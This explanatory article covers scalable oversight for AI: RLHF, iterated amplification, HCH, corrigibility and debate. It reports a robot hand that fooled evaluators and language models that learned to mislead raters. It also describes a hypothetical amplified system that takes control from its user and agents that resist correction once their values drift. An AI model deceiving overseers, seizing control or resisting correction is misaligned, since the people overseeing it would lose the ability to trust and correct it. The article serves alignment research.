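# Recursive human oversight for aligned AI: amplification, debate and the search for worst-case guarantees

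## The problem: supervising work that people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or check unaided. Developers train today's language models partly on human judgements of their output, so the training is limited by how well people can tell good output from bad. One family of proposals aims to extend that ability by breaking each hard judgement into pieces small enough for a person to handle, while keeping human judgement as the source of the training signal. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others worked out early versions at OpenAI from about 2017. Researchers still disagree about whether the proposals can work and whether they could ever justify trusting a system capable of irreversible harm.

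### Training on human approval

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. A programmer can write down a reward for winning at chess, but not for giving a helpful answer. People often recognise a helpful answer when they see one, so RLHF infers the reward from their choices.

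OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A second program, the reward model, estimates the reward function that best explains the choices so far, and the system trains to maximise that reward. Meanwhile, the person receives new pairs of clips, chosen where the reward model is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

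The reward model usually gives each output a number r and estimates the probability that a person prefers output a to output b as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training sets the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula models only what people choose, so it doesn't account for whether a is actually better than b.

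The method needs little human feedback because the reward model scores most of the system's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and Brown collected feedback on about 0.1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Language-model developers later applied the same method to pairs of texts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues explain that comparisons are used because comparing two machine-written answers takes less effort than writing a good example answer and provides extra information.

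### Where approval and quality come apart

OpenAI reported a failure in the same 2017 post. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. They could do so because they understood the task better than the evaluators could from the camera's view. When a system's work is beyond everyone involved, nobody has that better understanding. Shah and colleagues give the example of an ordinary player grading a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

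Training makes a judge's occasional errors more harmful, because it searches for whatever earns approval. Suppose that on some hard question one answer in 10,000 is correct and convincing, while one in 1,000 is wrong and just as convincing. A search that stops at the first convincing answer will end on a wrong one ten times out of eleven, even if the judge rejects 99.9% of wrong answers. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on answers that training has selected for their appeal to that judge. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving compared this to a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one.

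*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a controlled comparison between a language model trained on an ordinary, imperfect reward and one trained on the true standard, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every unit test. Training on the true standard raised correctness, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and so did the rate at which people accepted wrong work. People can also fail to approve good work. In question answering, the model trained purely for correctness gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators tended to mark its answers "unsure".

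The quality of human raters is often unknown. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no figures on whether raters agreed with one another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), committees of three human raters were right on 62.5% of 3,957 safety-relevant questions, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. The researchers had picked tasks that models find hard, so neither figure describes everyday use. On 12.7% of all the questions, the humans were right and the model was wrong, so people still had something to add.

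### Keeping the person, shrinking the question

A person who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge a part that determines whether the work is acceptable. Shah and colleagues use the example of a contract several thousand pages long. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client asked. If a second AI system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, the lawyer can quickly check whether the criticism is right. Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for the person's feedback, which should be as good as it would be if the person understood every reason the system had for its output and had unlimited time to reflect.

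The two main schemes are iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. In both, a person judges a small question, and the procedure uses that judgment to answer the large one.

The "human" in these schemes may be a person answering a subquestion, a sampled check in which people examine a small random share of the decisions without revealing to the system which ones, or a learned imitation, meaning a model that predicts what the person would have said. Developers already use learned imitations widely. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists several versions, including models that apply a written set of principles, models that grade against a rubric, and models trained to reproduce human verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger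 Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

Giving people smaller questions does not always make them better overseers. Shi and colleagues tried a method in which a model splits a task into subtasks, completes those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions that the benchmark model got wrong, where one wants a human, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one dataset the model had completed 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, and a different division of labour might work better.

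It is also unclear how much developers rely on such schemes today. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "some version of scalable oversight" is part of every leading company's plan. The two accounts probably differ partly because Irving counts models that grade other models against written principles as scalable oversight.

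### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee is an assurance that a system does well on typical inputs from a given distribution. A worst-case guarantee is an assurance that it does nothing unacceptable on any input, including rare inputs and ones that an adversary has chosen. A system that fails once in a million decisions will fail about a thousand times in a billion. That is tolerable if the failures are typing errors, but the system is unusable if each one wipes a hospital's records and their backups. If a single failure could make the system impossible to correct, no failures are acceptable.

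Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines when mistakes are tolerable. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people can collect new data and retrain before the damage adds up. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its overseers intend, on the order of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. If ρk is one unit, and ignoring constants, the total loss is about 100 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and about 1,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.001 per decision. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ equals the total value at stake, and the bound doesn't rule out losing all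 of it.

The argument for the bound compares the actual system with the intended one step by step. It takes the value of an output to be the value of the future if the system gives that output now and behaves as intended from then on. The total shortfall is then the sum, over all steps, of the gap in value between the intended output and the actual one. Learning theory bounds that sum for gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, if the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with only one low point). The losses of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, though he does not claim a proof. He also points out that low-stakes decisions can still do harm, because a world might deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

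For the other regime, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) sets the goal of avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while keeping good average performance. Ordinary testing is not enough to achieve this. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and the result holds only for inputs like those in the test. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that people might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the system will produce hundreds of millions in deployment.

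Average-case tests can miss differences in worst-case reliability. In one experiment, researchers trained a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, had contractors search for injuries it missed, and retrained it on what they found. On ordinary test stories, the original and final filters each let through 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. But contractors with an editing tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original filter and 26 minutes to fool the final one. By this worst-case measure, retraining made the filter twice as hard to fool, though a patient person could still do it within half an hour.

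### A wrong signal or a wrong model

A worst-case failure can arise in two ways. The training signal may be wrong on some question, so the overseer rewards a bad answer. Or the signal may be right every time it is used in training, but the trained model misbehaves on an input that did not come up in training. Shah and colleagues call the first specification gaming and the second goal misgeneralisation, though "wrong signal" and "wrong model" are plainer names.

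In the robot hand example, the signal was wrong because the evaluators approved of something they should have marked down. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example in which the model was wrong instead. Training had made Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The raters had not endorsed racism; Sparrow's good behaviour on factual questions had failed to carry over to poetry.

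Fixing a wrong signal requires a better overseer, which is the problem amplification and debate address most directly. If the model is wrong, it needs a wider range of training inputs, a deliberate search for failures, or some way of understanding it from the inside. When stakes are low, retraining can repair each new failure before it does much harm. This removes most of the second problem, so Christiano assumes low stakes to study the first alone. Repairing a wrong model also depends on a sound signal. Ziegler and colleagues assume an oversight process that can recognise a catastrophe in any example it is shown. Without one, an adversary could find an input that leads to catastrophe and the overseer would not flag it.

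The problem of the training signal and the problem of changing inputs overlap somewhat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives three conditions that must all hold if training on a stand-in task is to yield good work on the real one. Success at the stand-in must go with success at the real task during training, that link must survive a change in circumstances, and so must the model's skill. The second condition concerns both the signal and the change of inputs, as when a system learns from questions people can judge and then answers questions they cannot.

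### Some terms from complexity theory

Much of the theory of these schemes treats the overseer as a computer with limited time. The question is then what it can verify with help from a far more powerful machine it does not trust. This work repeatedly uses four ideas from the study of computation.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer can do easily, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many to carry out. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and write P for the class of yes-or-no questions that such procedures can answer.

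NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For example, filling in a large sudoku-style grid may take a long search, but checking a completed grid is quick. Most researchers believe that NP contains questions outside P, though nobody has proved it. Going from P to NP is like going from doing a task to recognising when someone else has done it well, an analogy that Shah and colleagues draw for RLHF.

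PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. This means asking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins. A winning strategy has to cover every reply, and ten possible replies at each of twenty turns give 10²⁰ lines of play, so writing the strategy out does not provide a short certificate. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger.

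An interactive proof replaces the written certificate with a conversation. A polynomial-time verifier, who may toss coins, questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with low probability. Suppose a prover claims that two balls differ in colour, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and will be right twenty times in a row less than once in a million attempts. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every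 problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every false claim and against every prover. But it assumes that the verifier carries out each small step correctly, and a person who is tired, biased or open to flattery cannot be relied on to do so. Much of the argument over these schemes is about how much of the guarantee still holds when the verifier is such a person.

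### Four views and what divides them

Supporters of amplification want to build a stronger overseer by letting a person delegate subquestions to many copies of a weaker assistant. Supporters of debate want to make rival systems expose each other's errors. Some researchers think that neither scheme can provide a worst-case guarantee until there is a theory of what reasoning is and when to trust it. Others think that testing, monitoring and correction can replace guarantees, at least for the systems now foreseen. Shah and colleagues lean toward this second view, preferring methods that fit into current training to methods with firmer theory that may not be ready in time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving grants that combining such methods could work but sees no strong argument that it will, because the evidence so far comes from systems that people can still mostly supervise.

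Someone can accept parts of several of these views, and which parts they accept depends on how they answer five questions. Can hard reasoning be split into short, separate steps? Does a weak judge reach the truth when stronger systems argue in front of it? Can a dishonest system hide a flaw that no rival can find? Does a fast model trained on a safe but slow procedure stay safe? Does a worst-case guarantee need a formal account of reasoning?

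## Amplification: a strong overseer built from many weak ones

In Christiano's proposal, a person facing a hard question delegates parts of it to copies of an AI assistant, and developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. The new assistant can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If this works, the overseer's ability rises along with the system's, while the standard for a good answer still comes from the person.

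In slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) set the proposal the goal of producing an aligned version of whatever AI techniques work. If the aligned version is weaker or more expensive, developers have a reason to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. So limiting AI to what people can follow isn't enough. Suppose a system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody understands. People can approve it blindly, or refuse it and permanently give up a large class of things AI could do for them. Christiano wants an overseer who can tell whether the design is sound.

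### Humans consulting HCH

The ideal behind the training is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which Christiano defined in 2016. Take a person H who has a fixed time to answer a question, and a machine to which H can put further questions. The machine answers each question exactly as H would if H had that same machine. Write H(q; M) for H's answer to question q with machine M at hand. HCH is then a machine M for which

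M(q) = H(q; M) for every question q.

The person consults copies of the person, who consult further copies, and so on down a tree with no bottom.

This equation can have more than one solution. If H forwards every question unchanged, any machine satisfies it. Worse, a machine that always gives the same answer may also be a solution if that answer is so manipulative that whoever reads it repeats it. Christiano accepts that HCH is not uniquely defined when questions can loop like this, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. Cutting the tree off at a finite depth removes the ambiguity. HCH₀(q) is H's answer with no machine, and HCHₙ₊₁(q) is H(q; HCHₙ). H can then do useful work by answering easy questions directly and passing on only questions simpler than the one received.

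Nobody knows how capable such a tree would be. Christiano once guessed that ten levels, with each copy of a person given one day and ten questions, would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, provided that the copies could refer one another to stored work. That tree would use more than a billion person-days. He added that most people are less optimistic.

Developers could add a learned predictor to this in two ways. They could have it predict what the whole tree would answer, but they would have no tree to check its predictions against. Or they could train it to predict what H would say after H consults the predictor. Christiano expects the second method to give worse predictions, but it needs only one person and one predictor at a time, so developers can collect the data.

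### The training procedure

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into an algorithm, iterated amplification. In simplified form, with Xₙ for the assistant after n rounds, it goes as follows:

1. Train X₀ to give the answers that H gives alone.
2. Let H answer harder questions by choosing subquestions, putting them to copies of Xₙ and combining the replies. Call this composite system Amplify(Xₙ).
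3. Train Xₙ₊₁ to give the answers that Amplify(Xₙ) gave.
4. Increase n by one and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is amplification and step 3 is distillation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which the new model copies the amplified system's answers. The full proposal it discusses adds oversight, in which the amplified system inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

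In practice, Christiano and colleagues run four processes in parallel instead of training in separate rounds. One records H's subquestions and final answers, and another trains a predictor H′ to make the same choices. A third uses H′ in place of H to produce many more answered questions, and the last trains the assistant on them. H′ needs much less data than the assistant would need to learn the task from examples, because H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. The team tested this on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of the person.

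The procedure resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without records of human games. A search through possible moves plays better than the program's neural network alone, and training teaches the network to choose the moves the search found. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, iterated amplification has no external standard for a good answer, so the assistant has to learn one from how H splits questions and weighs the replies.

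Part of the case for the scheme is that ten copies of an assistant working together only have to do somewhat better than one, because any improvement gives the next assistant something to learn. The copies can be wasteful, and they can work one after another if a task does not divide into parallel parts. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though they have to manage careers and rival interests, which the copies do not have. Christiano and colleagues count this as evidence for their central assumption.

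### Earlier and related schemes

In Christiano's earlier version, ALBA, the amplified overseer supplied a reward function for reinforcement learning. An expert trains a weak agent, several copies of that agent help to produce the reward for a stronger one, and so on. Christiano published it as code, with unfinished safety problems marked in the comments. Distillation can work by copying answers or by rewarding them. Christiano and colleagues used copying in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would need a reward.

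Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, also trains assistants for the overseer, but these help with evaluation. To judge a design for a computer chip, for example, a user might first train one assistant to estimate its speed and another to look for overheating. The user then compares whole designs using the assistants' reports, and those comparisons train the system that designs the chips, as in RLHF. The user could train the assistants in the same way, with help from simpler assistants. The method relies on evaluation being easier than the task itself at every level. The user only has to recognise a good result, whereas H in Christiano and colleagues' version of amplification has to show how to construct an answer from smaller answers. Leike's team nonetheless described their method as an instance of iterated amplification, because the overseer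 improves by using the systems already trained.

### One question through two levels

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Suppose the designs are a tram line and a busway (the figures here are invented). H starts with two subquestions, one about total cost over 30 years and one about usefulness.

The copy that receives the cost question asks two more questions. One reply estimates construction costs of $540 million for the tram and $120 million for the busway. The other estimates that 30 years of operation would cost $300 million for the tram and $540 million for the busway. The copy adds these up to get $840 million for the tram and $660 million for the busway, and reports that the busway is $180 million cheaper.

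The copy that receives the usefulness question also asks two more questions. It learns that the tram can carry 60,000 passengers a day and the busway 45,000, and that demand is 40,000 a day and growing by 1% a year. It reports that both designs are big enough today, but that the busway will be full in about 12 years.

H then has to decide whether room for growth after year 12 is worth $180 million. H makes this value judgement without having read any construction estimates, and the copy that estimated the tram's cost did so without any information about the passengers.

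Training builds this seven-member tree from the bottom. X₀ learns to answer questions like the four in the bottom row. In the next round, H answers questions like the two in the middle by consulting X₀ twice, and X₁ learns to answer them directly. One round later, H answers the top question by consulting X₁ twice, and X₂ learns to answer it directly. Each training example takes only one person and two calls to a model, so nobody ever assembles all seven members.

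### A tree too large to run

A binary tree, in which every member consults two others, has 2³ − 1 = 7 members at depth 2 and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, at depth 99. Each round of training adds one level, so X₉₉ approximates the larger tree after 99 rounds. If each round needs H to work on 10,000 questions, H works on about a million in total. Even if imperfect distillation meant a hundred times as many rounds, the total would be only about 100 million.

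The saving depends on the trained model finding shortcuts. A deep enough tree could play perfect chess by having its members examine every possible continuation, but distillation cannot produce a fast model that does the same unless there is a much quicker way to find perfect moves. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained assistant to drop the tree structure, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They regard this flexibility as important because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. It also means that being able to inspect each small step of the tree does not by itself guarantee that the final assistant is safe.

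### The argument by induction

The safety argument works like a mathematical induction, which establishes a claim for every whole number by showing that it holds at the start and carries over from each number to the next. It has three premises:

1. The first assistant, X₀, is safe.
2. If Xₙ is safe, then H working with copies of Xₙ is safe.
3. If H working with copies of Xₙ is safe, then the assistant Xₙ₊₁ trained on that combination is safe.

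If all three hold, every later assistant is safe, however capable it becomes. "Safe" here means the system does not try to do harm or escape correction. Christiano does not claim that the method would prevent every catastrophic mistake by a well-meaning system.

For the argument to work, each assistant must also be more capable than the last, since a system that does nothing is safe but useless. Suppose an assistant's ability is 10. If amplification adds 3 and distillation loses 1, the next assistant's ability is 12. If distillation loses 3, the next assistant is no better.

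The premise about X₀ is the easiest to defend, because a person can check most of what a weak assistant does. For amplification, Christiano appeals to how a group of conscientious people would behave. He expects many copies of himself to make an honest effort, look for mistakes and report them. But he also describes two ways such a group could go wrong even if every member means well. The ideas that spread best through a large group may push it towards goals that no member chose. The group may also build a dangerous optimiser by accident. For example, one copy asks what the user wants, another asks which action would best achieve that, and the combined answer may be to take control away from the user. To prevent this, H would need both good sense and an understanding of which kinds of optimisation lead to it.

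Distillation can still produce a flawed model even when the training signal is sound. The overseer, a person working with several copies of the previous assistant, has an advantage over the single model being trained, which helps it notice bad behaviour on the questions it examines.

The induction also requires each round to preserve safety fully. If each round preserved 99% of some desirable quality, 99 rounds would leave 37% of it. Human values are complicated and seem likely to drift when copied repeatedly. Christiano proposes passing on a different property that tends to repair itself.

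### Why corrigibility might sustain itself

That property is corrigibility. In Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), a corrigible system helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI, correct mistakes, stay informed and keep control of their resources.

He argues first that a system can learn this without knowing much about human values. It doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. The agent he has in mind acts on its overseer's current preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. If the agent is considering an action precisely because it would deceive the overseer, it should be able to predict that the overseer would object.

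Christiano thinks corrigible systems would also tend to correct their own errors. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would like the picture to improve, so when it helps design a successor, it tries to make the successor's picture more accurate. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. He compares the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes return the walker to the path.

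An agent that pursues its own version of the overseer's long-term values, and cooperates only because doing so currently serves that version, has no such protection. Once its version differs from the overseer's, it has a reason to resist correction. For amplification, the ravine would mean that a small drift in values does not build up over the rounds, as long as the system remains corrigible enough to notice the drift and help correct it. Developers could then treat a loss of corrigibility as a distinct event to guard against.

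Christiano acknowledges that the argument is informal. He also grants that some small changes to a corrigible mind would stop it being corrigible, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against a model failing on unfamiliar inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI safety, worries that a principle that looks harmless in a weak system could lead to extreme behaviour when a much more intelligent system reconsiders it. Christiano replies that he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle it applies explicitly, because people will have supervised the individual steps of its reasoning.

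Other critics question whether the basin exists. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* distinguishes Christiano's idea from the original one, in which corrigibility itself had no basin. Engineers could improve a system's other properties by repeated correction, but only if its willingness to accept correction was already secure. Christiano's idea is stronger because it requires that willingness itself to recover from small errors. An agent trained to win approval might care only about the approval, but his argument works only if the agent already cares about what the overseer wants and keeps caring as it learns and revises its concepts.

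### Capability, reliability and security

Christiano divides amplification into three problems. One is capability amplification, which means using an assistant to build a slower system that gives better answers. For example, an assistant may be unable to answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but able to give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre (about 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar). A person can ask for both figures and compare them.

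He calls a level of ability reachable if repeated amplification can get there from a given start. An obstruction is a dividing line that no amount of amplification can cross. For example, suppose H's brain contains an arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to every long string of digits, and H can apply the rule only by hearing the whole string. If no member of the tree has time to hear a whole string, no division of labour will recover the rule. It is harder to judge whether people who each have one day and have never seen calculus could together write a good textbook on general relativity. No member could understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group.

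Reliability amplification means combining assistants that occasionally fail into a system that fails much less often. Capability amplification makes this necessary, because larger computations have more steps that can fail. If an answer depends on 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

Voting helps a lot if errors are independent. If three copies carry out each step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two copies fail. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so all 1,000 steps succeed about 74% of the time. With five copies, each step's chance of failure falls to about 0.00001, and all 1,000 steps succeed about 99% of the time.

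Open-ended work has no single correct answer for the copies to agree on, so Christiano suggests that three assistants discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they find acceptable. This works only if good assistants can recognise good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every assistant picks at random because none can tell which is which, voting leaves the chance of a bad answer at 1%. The assistants also need similar abilities, because one malicious assistant that is much cleverer than the others could talk them into a bad choice. In a long project, they would also have to agree on a shared plan, so that the others could continue if the assistant that wrote it failed.

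Deliberation takes time that the assistants could have spent on the problem, so making them more reliable reduces their capability somewhat. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ units of ability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification removes Δ units and divides the error rate by R. Christiano argues that some mixture of rounds improves both capability and reliability if Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R. For example, if capability rounds add 3 units and multiply errors by 10, and reliability rounds remove 2 units and divide errors by 100, then two capability rounds and one reliability round add 4 units and leave the error rate unchanged. Christiano considered it plausible, but by no means certain, that real methods would meet the condition.

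Voting fails when the same input misleads every copy. Suppose each copy still errs on 1% of steps, but always on the same 1%. Testing single copies would show the same error rate as before, but on those steps even a thousand copies would all vote for the same wrong answer, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is still 0.00004. Voting can even make errors more likely. If an input gives each copy a 60% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time and a majority of five about 68%. A clever argument that persuades one copy of H to sabotage the work will probably persuade the others too.

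Security amplification is meant to deal with such inputs by building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. An attack is any message that makes a system stop cooperating, such as a threat, a trick or a persuasive bad argument.

Christiano hopes that simple questions contain no attacks and that a group can reduce complex questions to simple ones. He sketches a measure of complexity in which H picks questions at random by some sensible method, and µ(q) is the chance of picking q. The complexity of q is −log₂ µ(q), so a question that comes up once in 100 million picks has a complexity of about 27 bits. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40 bits, and people can split any question above 30 bits into simpler ones. A group can then break down a 40-bit question before any member sees it whole, so an attack on the group must be more complex than 40 bits.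 A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

He would trust a careful overseer to get through 10⁸ random questions without meeting an attack, but not 10³⁰. He estimated that ten people could write about 2 million test questions a year, and that deliberate searching would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Direct tests could therefore provide some evidence about the 10⁸ figure. The measure of complexity was a placeholder, and he was sure it was not the right one.

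### Meta-execution and how much an overseer should see

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for having a group answer a question without any member seeing all of it. Members exchange messages containing text and pointers to other messages or members. A member can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, send a question, or reply.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this with multiplication. Someone who wants to know 300 × 5,019 sends a message with a pointer in place of each number. The next member sees only a request to multiply item 1 by item 2. That member can open item 2 and find 5,019, or can ask another member whether item 1 equals 1 without opening it themselves. In the same way, a group could summarise a book even if no member reads more than a few lines.

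Members would handle arguments this way too. Suppose H behaves badly when it sees a particular phrase. If the phrase arrives in a long message, one member sees one word, another sees a second, and a third works with a description of the sentence's structure. An attacker would have to get the members to put the phrase together themselves, and the members could make that harder by varying their wording at random. A persuasive bad argument is harder to neutralise, because at some point the members have to evaluate it. Christiano hoped they could judge it abstractly, by asking whether one kind of premise supports one kind of conclusion, but he could not rule out an argument that would convince people at every level of abstraction.

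Seeing less also makes an overseer less able. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only a small amount of information at a time, while a high-bandwidth overseer sees enough to use ordinary human judgement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 900 million possible two-word messages, few enough that developers could imagine checking a large share of them. There are about 10⁸⁹ possible 20-word messages, which is far too many to check. But people can use many of their skills only when they see the whole input. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of a fluent translator, who can translate a French sentence into English but cannot write down the rules for doing so. If no member of the group may read the whole sentence, the group loses that skill.

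Christiano accepted the loss. After enough rounds, he wrote, the group might not know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He was willing to replace the human overseer with an impoverished one that could respond only to the billion most common questions, provided that enough copies of it could still eventually reach any conclusion an intelligent system could. The group would have to get lost expertise from outside, for example by consulting translators, and weigh the value of their advice against the risk of an attack hidden in it. He thought that if amplification works well, there is about an even chance that it will use a small core of reasoning that people understand explicitly. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messier core learned from people.

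It is hard to restrict what the overseer sees enough to prevent attacks from succeeding while still letting it reason well. Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to do this in 2016. In a note he later added to the proposal, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. Without something to supplement it, the second premise of the induction is unsupported for inputs an adversary has chosen, so the argument gives no worst-case guarantee.

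## Debate: rival systems before a weaker judge

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a person, and training rewards the one the person declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Amplification relies on copies of an assistant that all make an honest effort, but debate doesn't need an honest assistant to start from, because each system gains by exposing the other's errors. Its supporters hope that honesty will be the winning strategy.

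### The game

The simplest version goes as follows:

1. Two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the side that said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, so neither is cleverer than the other. They may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. As in RLHF, a reward model can judge most debates in place of people, and it can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

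Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Alice would have lost by switching to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, because that would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two sides thought mattered most, not a full list of each place's advantages.

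Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make every part of a story fit together, while an opponent can win by finding one part that doesn't. They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. They hope that, if it holds, the game will settle into a state where both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play, which trains a system against copies of itself, will find that state. Self-play worked for Go, but they knew of no theory that predicts when it should converge. In one failure they describe, both systems become honest and forget how to catch lies, then one starts lying again and wins for a while. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory of scalable oversight. Most of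 the theorems below show that a winning honest strategy exists, but they leave open whether training would find it.

### One path through a large tree

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure. Suppose Alice claims that the answer to some question is yes. Alice moves left or right, Bob replies left or right, and Alice moves once more. The judge then applies a quick test to the final position, and Alice wins if the result is yes. The results for all eight final positions are:

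| Alice's first move | Bob's reply | If Alice ends left | If Alice ends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | No | Yes |
| Left | Right | Yes | No |
| Right | Left | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Right | No | No |

The question is whether Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, some last move gives a yes. The answer is yes, because opening left is such a move. If the one yes in the second row were a no, Bob could reply right to either opening, and every last move would then give a no. The answer would be no, and Bob would win. In both versions, the side telling the truth wins if it plays perfectly, and the judge tests only one of the eight positions.

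The argument extends to any number of turns if we work backwards from the end. A position is winning for Alice if, on her turn, at least one move leads to a winning position for her or, on Bob's turn, every move does. The answer to the nested question is worked out the same way, so with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. A game with 100 turns and two options at each has about 10³⁰ final positions, but the judge reads only 100 moves and tests one position. By a standard result in complexity theory, every PSPACE question can be written as a game like this, with a polynomial number of turns and a polynomial-time test at the end, so debate with perfect play lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE. Without a debate, a judge who could only check a single system's answer would be limited to NP.

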